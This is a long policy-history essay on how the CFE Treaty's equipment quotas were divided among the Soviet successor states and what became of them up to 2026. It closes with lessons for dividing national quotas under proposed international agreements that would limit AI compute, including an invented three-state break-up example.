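Russia and Ukraine divided the fleet's assets in November 1997. Russia kept naval forces in Ukraine, where a bilateral agreement limited their combat aircraft. By June 1998 Russia had completed more than half of the joint reduction, and the US government expected the two states to finish the rest now that they had divided the fleet. Its 1998 report gives the original totals of 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces, which include the equipment already reduced.

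In October 2001 Ukraine announced that it had completed its reduction obligations by converting its last 131 armoured combat vehicles to civilian use. But in 2011 the US State Department still listed Ukraine's part of the naval infantry and coastal defence reduction as unfulfilled, while making no such complaint about Russia's. Ukraine may have been referring only to its ordinary treaty liability, or the two governments may have had different shares of the joint reduction in mind.

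## What became of the national quotas, 1993 to 2026

The disputes over missing weapons did not change the quotas. Russia was the first of the eight successor states to want its Tashkent share revised. Its national quota was large enough, but it could keep only 700 tanks, 580 armoured combat vehicles and 1,280 artillery pieces in active units in its Leningrad and North Caucasus districts combined.

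### Russia asks for more on the flanks

When Moscow accepted the flank limits in 1990, the North Caucasus lay well inside the Soviet Union, with the Transcaucasus district between it and Turkey. The 1992 division gave the Transcaucasus district's share of the limits to Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia and made the North Caucasus a Russian border region.

*When the Past Meets the Future* (Zellner and Dunay, 1998) dates Russia's demand to drop the flank limits to March 1993. In June, Defence Minister Pavel Grachev declared that the limits had to change, and in September President Boris Yeltsin wrote to Western leaders about the demand. According to the Federation of American Scientists chapter on the flanks, the general staff wanted to exempt 400 tanks, 2,420 armoured combat vehicles and 820 artillery pieces so that it could field one more mechanised division.

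That is far more equipment than one division needs. The figures and Russia's active allowances add up to exactly 1,100 tanks, 3,000 armoured combat vehicles and 2,100 artillery pieces. The general staff had probably chosen round totals for the flanks as a whole and subtracted those allowances.

Russia could not have met this demand from its neighbours' quotas alone. Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Moldova had a combined quota of 870 armoured combat vehicles, and even if they had given Russia all of it, Russia would have had only 1,450 in active units, less than half of what it wanted. Their quotas could have covered the 400 tanks it asked for, which were fewer than half of the four states' 870.

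Russia exceeded the flank limits when they took effect in November 1995, during its first war in Chechnya. NATO had resisted revising the limits for two years, but it was now preparing to admit new members in eastern Europe and wanted to keep Moscow's cooperation, as Zellner and Dunay explain. The parties settled the matter at their review conference in May 1996 with the Flank Document, an annex to the *Final Document of the First Conference* (1996).

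The Flank Document made the zone smaller. It removed the Pskov, Volgograd and Astrakhan regions and part of the Rostov region, so that Russian equipment there no longer counted against the flank limits. A second set of limits covers all Russian equipment in the zone as originally drawn, whether active or stored:

| Russia, original flank zone | Tashkent limits | Limits from 31 May 1999 |
|---|---|---|
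| Battle tanks | 1,300 | 1,800 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 1,380 | 3,700 |
| Artillery pieces | 1,680 | 2,400 |
| Total | 4,360 | 7,900 |

Until that date Russia could have even more, 8,716 weapons in all. The four small states' quotas stayed the same, but Russia could now station almost twice as much equipment near them.

### The fear of pressure on weaker states

The Flank Document also gave Russia the right to make the fullest possible use of reallocations of the Tashkent quotas. For example, if Georgia gave up 50 of its quota of 220 tanks, Russia could have 750 active tanks on the flanks instead of 700. Such reallocations had to be freely negotiated and respect the sovereignty of the states involved.

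The Tashkent Agreement already allowed transfers by consent, so this added little in law. It mattered more politically, because all 30 parties had now endorsed Russia's interest in its neighbours' quotas. Russia had troops in Georgia and Moldova, and neither country was in a strong position to refuse a Russian request.

On the day the conference ended, Georgia attached a statement, reproduced in Overheid.nl's *Statements of the Chairman of the First Conference to Review the Operation* (1997). Georgia accepted reallocation only through free negotiation and "with full respect for the sovereignty of Georgia and for its Constitution". Ukraine, Azerbaijan and Moldova also objected, chiefly because they thought the document might let Russia station equipment on their land without permission. NATO governments replied that it gave Russia no such right, and some told the four states that they had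 misunderstood it. When the four raised the issue of the Russian troops in the Joint Consultative Group, Russia always answered that this was a bilateral matter.

Zellner and Dunay report that all four states approved the document only in the last days before the 15 May 1997 deadline and attached declarations to protect their position. Russia declared in turn that other states' declarations did not affect its own rights.

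The US Senate shared some of these worries. One senator said parts of the text "could be construed as granting special rights to Russia to intimidate its neighbors", according to the Congressional Record (1997). The Arms Control Association's *CFE 'Flank' Accord Enters into Force; Senate Warns Russia on Deployments* records a blunter question to the Clinton administration: "did you sell out the Caucasus in order to get Poland in?" Officials answered that without the new agreement there might be no flank limits on Russia.

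Washington had also offered to mediate between Russia and the other Tashkent signatories. US officials told the Senate that this would let the smaller states negotiate on more equal terms, though a mediator who wanted the agreement to succeed might equally have encouraged a small state to give way.

The Senate approved the Flank Document by 100 votes to 0 on 14 May 1997 (Voteview, *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 67*, 1997), but attached conditions. One required a joint statement by all sixteen NATO members, which the White House (1997) certified to Congress. According to the full text in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Adoption of CFE Flank Document* (1997), every state keeps the right to use its notified quota in full, and any reallocation requires the "freely expressed consent" of all the states concerned.

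Azerbaijan obtained something stronger, a joint statement in which the United States supported its right to maintain that the reallocation clause would not be used in its case at all.

The Senate's main concern was the word "freely", which was also the hardest part to apply. A state that gives up 50 tanks under pressure signs the same notification as one that does so willingly, and the treaty has no body that could determine which had happened. However, the joint statement gave a small state sixteen governments to appeal to if Russia pressured it.

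### From quotas to national ceilings

By then the parties had begun to renegotiate the whole treaty. NATO was about to admit Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, which belonged to the treaty's eastern group, so a limit for each group no longer made much sense. The alternative was a separate limit for each state, but the parties disagreed about how high to set these limits.

In February 1997 NATO proposed starting from the quotas each state had already notified. Russia wanted to lower the limits to the number of weapons each state held on 16 November 1995. Russia's proposal would have cut NATO's limits by 19 to 36 per cent, depending on the type of weapon, but Russia's by only 5 to 14 per cent. Applied literally in the Caucasus, it would have limited Armenia to 102 tanks and Azerbaijan to 285. This would have replaced equal quotas with a ratio of almost three to one and rewarded Azerbaijan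 for exceeding its limit.

NATO's starting point prevailed. The Joint Consultative Group's *Decision Adopted by the States Parties* (1997) allows the first national ceilings to "equate to, but not exceed" the latest notified quotas. None of the eight successor states had to defend its Tashkent share again, because each could keep it by declining to offer a cut.

The 30 parties signed the *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* in Istanbul on 19 November 1999. The next table compares its ceilings with the Tashkent quotas. A single number means the limit did not change.

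| | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Aircraft | Helicopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 6,400 → 6,350 | 11,480 → 11,280 | 6,415 → 6,315 | 3,450 → 3,416 | 890 → 855 |
| Ukraine | 4,080 | 5,050 | 4,040 | 1,090 | 330 |
| Belarus | 1,800 | 2,600 | 1,615 | 260 → 294 | 80 |
| Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia, each | 220 | 220 | 285 | 100 | 50 |
| Moldova | 210 | 210 | 250 | 50 | 50 |
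| Kazakhstan | 0 → 50 | 0 → 200 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 15 | 0 → 20 |
| Sum | 13,150 | 20,000 | 13,175 | 5,150 → 5,165 | 1,500 → 1,485 |

The only transfer of ground quota was from Russia to Kazakhstan. Georgia and the Senate had feared transfers to Russia from the other successor states, but the Caucasus states, Moldova and Ukraine kept their full tank quotas.

This does not prove that the guarantees of consent protected them. The smaller flank zone had already given Russia most of what it wanted, so Russia had less reason to ask its neighbours for quota and lost little by giving some up. Lachowski (2003), in *Conventional arms control in Europe*, lists only 4,982 Russian tanks in the treaty area at the start of that year, and none in Kazakhstan's strip.

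The aircraft and helicopter figures balance only if Slovakia is included. Its aircraft quota fell from 115 to 100 and its helicopter quota rose from 25 to 40. The simplest explanation is that Russia gave 34 aircraft to Belarus, 20 helicopters to Kazakhstan and 15 helicopters to Slovakia, and that Slovakia gave 15 aircraft to Kazakhstan. With these changes, the quotas of the old eastern group still add up to exactly 6,800 aircraft and 2,000 helicopters, the limits set in 1990.

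But the eight successors' quotas now totalled 15 more aircraft than the Soviet Union's 5,150, which the Tashkent Agreement did not allow. All eight signed the new table anyway. Lachowski's list gives the changed figures as the limits in force in January 2003. The 1999 agreement was not in force then, so the states must have made the transfers by notification under the original treaty.

Western states gave up much more. The United States accepted a ceiling of 1,812 tanks in place of a quota of 4,006, and Germany 3,444 in place of 4,069. Most of the quota they gave up was unused, but Russia and Ukraine also had unused quota and offered no cuts.

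The 1999 agreement also let Russia keep 600 more tanks and 400 more artillery pieces in active units than it could in 1992. Russia had been required to store exactly these numbers on the flanks, so the parties had evidently dropped that requirement. Ukraine and Belarus still had to store as much as before.

The agreement also made transfers easier. Within a five-year period, a state could raise its ceiling by a limited amount if another state made a matching cut. Armenia could add up to 44 tanks, a fifth of its ceiling. If Bulgaria had cut its ceiling by 44 tanks, Armenia could have raised its own to 264 without needing Azerbaijan's consent under the treaty. Larger increases still required the consent of every party.

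New "territorial ceilings" limited the ground equipment on a state's land, including foreign equipment. Armenia's territorial ceiling for tanks was 220, the same as its national ceiling, so a permanent Russian base with 70 tanks would have left room for only 150 Armenian ones. Russia could have used part of a host state's allowance without a transfer of quota, but only with that state's explicit consent.

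These rules never took effect. NATO's members and most of the others refused to ratify the agreement until Russia kept the promises it had made in Istanbul about its forces in Georgia and Moldova. Russia rejected that condition for ratification, and by January 2003 only Belarus had completed the process. The original treaty and its quotas remained in force.

### Armenia and Azerbaijan before the war of 2020

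Both states were still declaring holdings within their quotas in January 2003:

| | Quota of each state | Armenia | Azerbaijan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 220 | 110 | 220 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 220 | 140 | 210 |
| Artillery pieces | 285 | 229 | 282 |
| Combat aircraft | 100 | 6 | 54 |
| Attack helicopters | 50 | 8 | 15 |

Azerbaijan's ground figures are too close to the limits to be a coincidence. It had declared far more in 1995, so the quota seems to have influenced what it declared, though not necessarily everything it had. Armenia used only half of its tank quota. The equal limits therefore allowed Azerbaijan a lawful two-to-one lead in tanks, which Armenia could have removed by buying another 110.

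This restraint did not last. Azerbaijan rearmed with its oil income, and by 2011 the US State Department was again reporting that the country had more weapons than its quotas allowed. Official data for 2019, the last full year before the war, still showed holdings above the limits. Russia was among Azerbaijan's main suppliers and also armed Armenia.

The Joint Consultative Group, which decided by consensus, still could not enforce a quota against Azerbaijan. Still no government declared the weapons of the Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh. After Russia suspended the treaty in 2007, it also no longer considered itself obliged to admit inspectors to its base in Armenia.

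The 1990 treaty's five weapons categories also left out much of what Azerbaijan bought. They did not cover loitering munitions, which circle over a target before diving into it, and states did not normally count armed drones as combat aircraft. In the war of autumn 2020, Azerbaijan used both to destroy large numbers of Armenian tanks and guns, and it might have won even if it had kept to its limit of 220 tanks.

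The quotas did provide an agreed standard for judging the build-up. Azerbaijan could not claim that it was entitled to 300 tanks, and the yearly declarations let Armenia see part of the growth. It is impossible to tell whether Azerbaijan would have bought more without a quota.

### Suspension and withdrawal

Russia notified the other parties in July 2007 that it would suspend the treaty on 12 December. The Netherlands, the treaty's depositary, lists the objections of six NATO members in its Treaty Database. The United States pointed out that the treaty had no clause on suspension and said that Russia's obligations continued. Russia replied that the right to withdraw included the lesser right to suspend.

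For several years the other parties continued to treat Russia as fully bound by the treaty. In November 2011 the United States, Britain and the Netherlands stopped sending Russia data and accepting its inspections, and Moldova did the same in December. All four kept carrying out the treaty with all the other parties.

Russia gave notice of withdrawal from the CFE Treaty on 9 June 2023, more than a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and left on 7 November. It blamed NATO's enlargement and the failure to ratify the 1999 agreement, and called Finland's entry into NATO "the last straw". Russia was no longer bound by its quota, about half of the Soviet Union's, and no other state inherited it.

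All 22 NATO members that were parties then suspended the treaty. The first suspension, Bulgaria's, took effect on the day Russia left, and Spain was the last to give notice, in July 2024. The members suspended the treaty instead of withdrawing so that they could resume it later. Turkey, which had always wanted limits on Russian forces near its borders, wrote that the treaty's system of limits, "including the flank regime", was still needed.

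Most of these governments relied on the doctrine of fundamental change of circumstances, which US senators had asked about in 1991. In its 2023 note, the United States argued that nobody had foreseen a full-scale invasion of one party by another, and that Russia's participation had been an essential basis of the treaty. Without a suspension, the United States would have had to keep to limits that no longer applied to Russia.

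The depositary's record to August 2026, together with national announcements, gives this position for the eight successor states:

| | Latest position |
|---|---|
| Russia | Withdrew on 7 November 2023 |
| Georgia | Notified suspension on 22 November 2023 |
| Moldova | Notified suspension on 4 June 2024, effective after 150 days |
| Belarus | Notified full suspension on 12 June 2024 |
| Kazakhstan | Notified suspension on 2 December 2025 |
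| Ukraine | Announced in July 2025 that it had begun to suspend; no notification recorded |
| Armenia | No notification recorded |
| Azerbaijan | No notification recorded |

Belarus first suspended the treaty in October 2023, only towards Poland and the Czech Republic, and Poland objected. A Belarusian law of 24 May 2024 extended the suspension to all parties, according to Ukrinform's *Belarus suspends Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. Kazakhstan halted its participation by a presidential decree, which TASS's *Kazakhstan halts participation in CFE Treaty* dates to 17 November 2025.

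Ukraine's position is the least clear. Frolova's *Ukraine Withdraws From CFE Arms Treaty Amid Shift in Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that the foreign ministry announced a suspension on 28 July 2025, although the headline calls it a withdrawal. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Begins Process to Exit CFE Treaty* adds that the ministry had only started the process, and that it wanted to remove legal restrictions dating from a time when Ukraine relied on diplomacy. Until Ukraine notifies the depositary, the other parties have no formal suspension to act on.

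On this record, Ukraine still has a quota of 4,080 tanks, and Armenia and Azerbaijan have 220 each. Since every other remaining party has suspended the treaty, these three states have obligations under it only to one another. Armenia and Azerbaijan, whose demands for more tanks helped to delay the 1992 agreement, are the only two of the eight successor states that have neither left the treaty nor announced a suspension.

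## What the case offers to limits on AI compute

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Several proposals would limit it by international agreement, and a party to such an agreement could break up, as the Soviet Union did.

A compute quota would cap the computing power a state may have. Chips differ in speed, so proposals often count them in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that can perform 989 trillion operations a second. A treaty could instead limit the arithmetic used to train a single AI system, which researchers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP). If a party to the treaty breaks up, its successors have to divide a national quota but not a limit on each training run.

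### A draft agreement without national quotas

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans until it is safe. They would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training, so the draft limits compute instead.

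The proposed agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than some well-known 2025 models used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Any group of connected chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so small unmonitored groups would be of little use for a banned run.

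Each state must enforce these rules on the companies in its jurisdiction, but no state has a quota. It may have any number of chips, as long as inspectors can monitor them. If a party broke into three states, or two parties merged, the limit on each training run would still be 10²⁴ FLOP. A limit of this kind avoids most of the bargaining that took place before Tashkent.

The draft's articles on training, chips, disputes, amendment and withdrawal contain no rule on who inherits the treaty when a party splits or merges. Under Article I, only parties may own chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A new state that had not yet signed could therefore break the agreement on its first day just by having data centres.

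The withdrawal article does not fit this case either, because a province that becomes independent has not withdrawn from anything. The article requires a state that leaves to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that parties need not enforce the ban on non-signatories themselves, but must assist or at least not impede reasonable measures against them. Under the draft, those measures can go as far as military strikes on AI hardware. A new state would therefore have good reason to want its legal position settled quickly.

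The draft's Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China and could act only if both agreed. If either country broke up, its successor states might dispute the seat, as the republics disputed Russia's claim to be sole heir to the CFE Treaty. Amendments also need the Council's consensus, so a disputed seat could block an amendment meant to settle the dispute.

Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement outside the treaty for Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan would declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and accept inspections, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. The arrangement for the Baltic states was similar, but the Soviet Union was responsible for the weapons there, whereas Taiwan would have to accept duties for its own factories and chips.

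One provision could still lead to national quotas. The Executive Council may limit total annual production of AI chips so that no state can stockpile them and then leave. The draft does not divide this production among states. If the limit were tight enough to cause a shortage, governments would probably demand fixed shares, and if a party later broke up, its successors would have to divide its share.

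### Other proposals and the rules in force

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement between states, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States would join partly to keep access to advanced chips. Belfield acknowledges that critics may object to a divide between states that are allowed a dangerous capability and those that are not. Such a divide would make the break-up of a state more like the Soviet nuclear case, in which the United States insisted that only one successor keep the weapons.

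In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "pause button" that would prevent training runs above a critical amount of compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already included a draft treaty for a moratorium on dangerous AI development.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Each country would publicly declare its compute, according to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, notes that the plan also sets worldwide caps for different kinds of use. One cap allows 100,000 H100-equivalents for services that keep no record of what consumers ask, and another allows 100 billion for services without that privacy guarantee. Because these caps are worldwide, a new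 border would not change them.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that Plan A might also need tradable permits for consumer chips if production grew to about twice its current level. Holders could sell these permits, whereas under the Tashkent Agreement any interested state could block a transfer of tank quota. But somebody would still have to decide who received the first permits.

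The closest thing to national chip quotas so far was an American export rule of January 2025, which Washington has since rescinded. It put most countries in a middle tier with "strict caps on GPU access", according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* (GPUs are the main type of AI chip). If such caps are the same for every country, a country that splits into three triples its total allowance unless somebody lowers them. The eight Soviet successors could not gain in this way, because their CFE quotas had to fit within the old Soviet total.

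No international quota for AI chips or training was in force in early December 2026. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described the international proposals as still at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage" and as dependent on technology that is not yet reliable enough, such as meters built into chips.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have since agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*,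 2026). None of these reported commitments limits how many chips either country may have.

### An invented break-up

In an invented example, a bloc has a quota of 10 million equally fast chips but holds 12 million, so it must dispose of 2 million. It then breaks into three states, A, B and C, which agree to divide the quota 50:30:20. State C refuses to declare its chips.

| Millions of chips | Quota | Actual holdings | Excess | Excess declared |
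|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| State B | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| State C | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | none |
| Sum | 10.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Under an individual rule, each state must remove the chips it holds above its own quota. A and B remove 500,000 each. C must remove 1 million, but without a declaration the other parties have no agreed figure to hold it to. The rule therefore removes 1 million of the 2 million excess chips and leaves 11 million in the former bloc.

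A joint rule, like the one the CFE parties adopted in Oslo, also requires the three states' reductions to add up to the bloc's original excess. A and B have declared reductions of only 1 million chips out of the required 2 million, so the other parties know that 1 million are missing. They can also work out that C has 3 million chips (12 − 5.5 − 3.5 = 3) if A's and B's declarations are accurate.

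The joint rule recovers more only if somebody acts on this figure. Suppose A and B agree to cover the shortfall in proportion to their quotas. A would remove another 625,000 chips and B another 375,000, leaving A with 4.375 million, B with 2.625 million and C with 3 million. The total would be back to 10 million, but A and B would be below their quotas because of C's refusal, and C would have 30 per cent of the chips with only 20 per cent of the quota.

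They would probably decline. The joint rule would then recover the same 1 million chips as the individual rule, and another million would be recorded as missing. This is roughly what happened with the unclaimed weapons in the Caucasus.

The calculation also depends on the bloc's last declaration. If the bloc had declared only 11 million of its 12 million chips, the joint excess would be 1 million. A's and B's reductions would cover it, and nothing would appear missing. If the bloc had declared all 12 million but A was hiding 200,000 of its own, the subtraction would wrongly add those to C's total.

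The other parties would have an advantage that the CFE parties lacked, because AI chips typically last only a few years, as Scher and colleagues note, while tanks last for decades. A few companies also make nearly all the advanced chips, so the other parties could refuse to supply C until it made a declaration. If a fifth of C's original chips wore out each year and it could not replace them, its 3 million would fall to 1.8 million in two years, which is below its quota. MIRI's governance team similarly argues that a coalition could restrain states outside its proposed agreement by controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. This would work less well against a state with its own chip industry, and China already has an emerging one.

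### How chips differ from tanks

AI chips are concentrated in data centres, which makes them easier to count. Scher and colleagues think a site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A successor state's claim about its largest data centres would therefore be fairly easy to check, even if its government did not cooperate.

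But concentration also makes an agreed ratio harder to apply. Czechoslovakia's general staff could move tanks to fit the agreed shares, whereas moving a million chips could require new buildings and a power supply at their destination. If most of the old state's data centres were in one successor, that state would have the advantage Ukraine had in 1992, because it could keep what was on its territory if the talks failed.

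Technology could reduce this advantage. The MIRI draft allows for remote switches that disable chips when inspectors cannot verify how a state is using them. Scher and colleagues also mention two stronger measures that they left out of the draft. One is to build chips that stop working without regular approval from several parties, and the other is to put important data centres in third countries. A successor that held chips it could not run would have less to bargain with. Like the Soviet forces in Germany, data centres in a third country would be outside every successor's territory, so the successors could still dispute who owned them.

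People can also use chips located in another country. A Chinese company that cannot legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. This could make a division easier, since a successor with few data centres could accept a small quota and rent what it needed from a neighbour, which was not possible with tanks. But it would be hard to decide whose quota a rented chip should count towards, because a limit based on location would miss a state that did most of its computing abroad.

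A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts rented chips according to where the customer is based. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres need a licence for the chips they use to provide "significant" computing power to any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau, or in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A company's headquarters can move more easily than a data centre, and if a country broke up, a parent and its subsidiary could end up in different states.

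Foreign ownership makes division harder for the same reason. The American rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries, but exempts some deliveries to companies with American headquarters or parents. A chip in Malaysia may therefore belong to an American company. The MIRI draft lets private owners keep their chips under monitoring, so foreign ownership would continue under a treaty.

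In the invented example, suppose that a company based in A owns 500,000 of the chips in B. Counted by location, A has 5.5 million chips and B has 3.5 million, so each must remove 500,000. Counted by owner, A has 6 million and must remove 1 million, while B has 3 million and need not remove any. Either method counts 9 million chips in total and requires the removal of 1 million. But if each state chooses the method that gives it the lower count, A counts by location and B by owner, and together they declare only 8.5 million. The company's 500,000 chips are in neither declaration, and the two states need to remove only 500,000 in all.

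Before dividing a quota, the parties to an agreement on compute would need a rule on whether compute counts toward the owner's share or the host's. That rule would need to be as definite as the Tashkent Agreement's rule on former Soviet troops abroad.

Because chips have a short life, a bad division of them would do less lasting harm. Armenia and Azerbaijan still have the tank quotas of 1992, but a state with too few chips could make up the difference from the next few years' production. Reductions would also be easier, because a state could stop replacing worn-out chips instead of destroying working ones. But the reduction period would have to be much shorter than the CFE Treaty's 40 months, because many of the chips could be obsolete by then.

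Broken chips could cause the same trouble as the wrecked tanks in the Caucasus. Under the MIRI draft, a defective chip counts as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction. This prevents states from hiding chips by reporting them as broken, but it also gives a successor state a reason to refuse a data centre full of broken chips.

Efficiency gains are a harder problem, because the same number of chips can produce more powerful AI each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given AI capability level falls by a factor of three a year. At that rate, 10 million chips could do after two years what would have taken 90 million at the start. Counting in H100-equivalents accounts for faster chips but not for better training methods. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods and lets the agreement's technical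 body propose lower thresholds.

For a national quota, this would probably mean lowering the total repeatedly. If the successors had agreed on fixed numbers, as at Tashkent, every cut could reopen the argument about shares. Agreeing on percentages would make that less likely. With shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, a cut in the total from 10 million chips to 4 million would automatically give successors A, B and C 2 million, 1.2 million and 800,000 chips. Percentages would not help if only one successor had the better methods, because equal numbers of chips would no longer give equal capability.

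### A succession clause or a deadline

The CFE case suggests that a succession clause should be written in advance. Without one, the republics had to argue about who the heirs were as well as about their shares. Governments may find it easier to agree on a rule before a break-up, when they do not yet know which side of a new border it will benefit. The eight Soviet successors agreed in advance on one small automatic transfer, for the rocket forces' personnel carriers.

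A clause in a compute agreement could make each successor state a party at once, keep the old total in force, and set provisional quotas based on where the chips were. The MIRI draft requires each state to keep a register of the location, type and number of chips in its large clusters, and to update it at least every 90 days. In the invented example, such a register would have shown 3 million chips in C before the break-up. If each state's provisional quota were ten-twelfths of the chips on its territory, C would have a quota of 2.5 million and would have to remove 500,000, even if it never declared anything.

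The rule would also give a central government an incentive to move chips out of a province it expected to lose, as the Soviet army moved tanks beyond the Urals before the treaty was signed. An earlier reference date, like the one in the Baltic statement of October 1991, would reduce that incentive. Governments might still refuse to sign a clause that planned for their own dissolution, especially if they faced separatist movements.

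Others might argue that no formula would survive a change of power, and that a procedure and a deadline matter more. Two critics of Plan A support parts of this argument, although both discuss relations between the United States and China rather than succession. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a common danger does not settle disagreements over relative power, such as who keeps the technological lead. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A has almost no procedure for settling disputes between governments, short of destroying each other's compute, and that states would hesitate to sign without one.

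In a reply to the essay, one of the plan's authors defends the loose structure, arguing that states would have to "muddle through" case by case, but that greater openness about research and each side's power to destroy the other's compute would still improve on the present situation. Relying on procedure also has a weakness, because the essay suggests that any procedure acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing, and vice versa.

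The Soviet case gives this second view some support, because the final quotas followed neither Russia's formula nor Ukraine's, and the approaching Helsinki summit probably helped end the talks. But Czechoslovakia's two-to-one formula worked well, so a formula can work when the successor states are on good terms and neither has much to gain by rejecting it.

A deadline also needs a consequence for missing it. Azerbaijan missed the CFE deadline for reductions and kept its surplus weapons because the other parties had no agreed way to make it comply.

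For compute, the obvious consequence would be to stop deliveries of new chips. It would be better to stop them only for a state that had not declared its chips by the deadline, so that A and B in the example could settle their own shares while C's stock wore out. If deliveries stopped for all three states until they agreed, C could hold up A's and B's supplies by refusing to negotiate.
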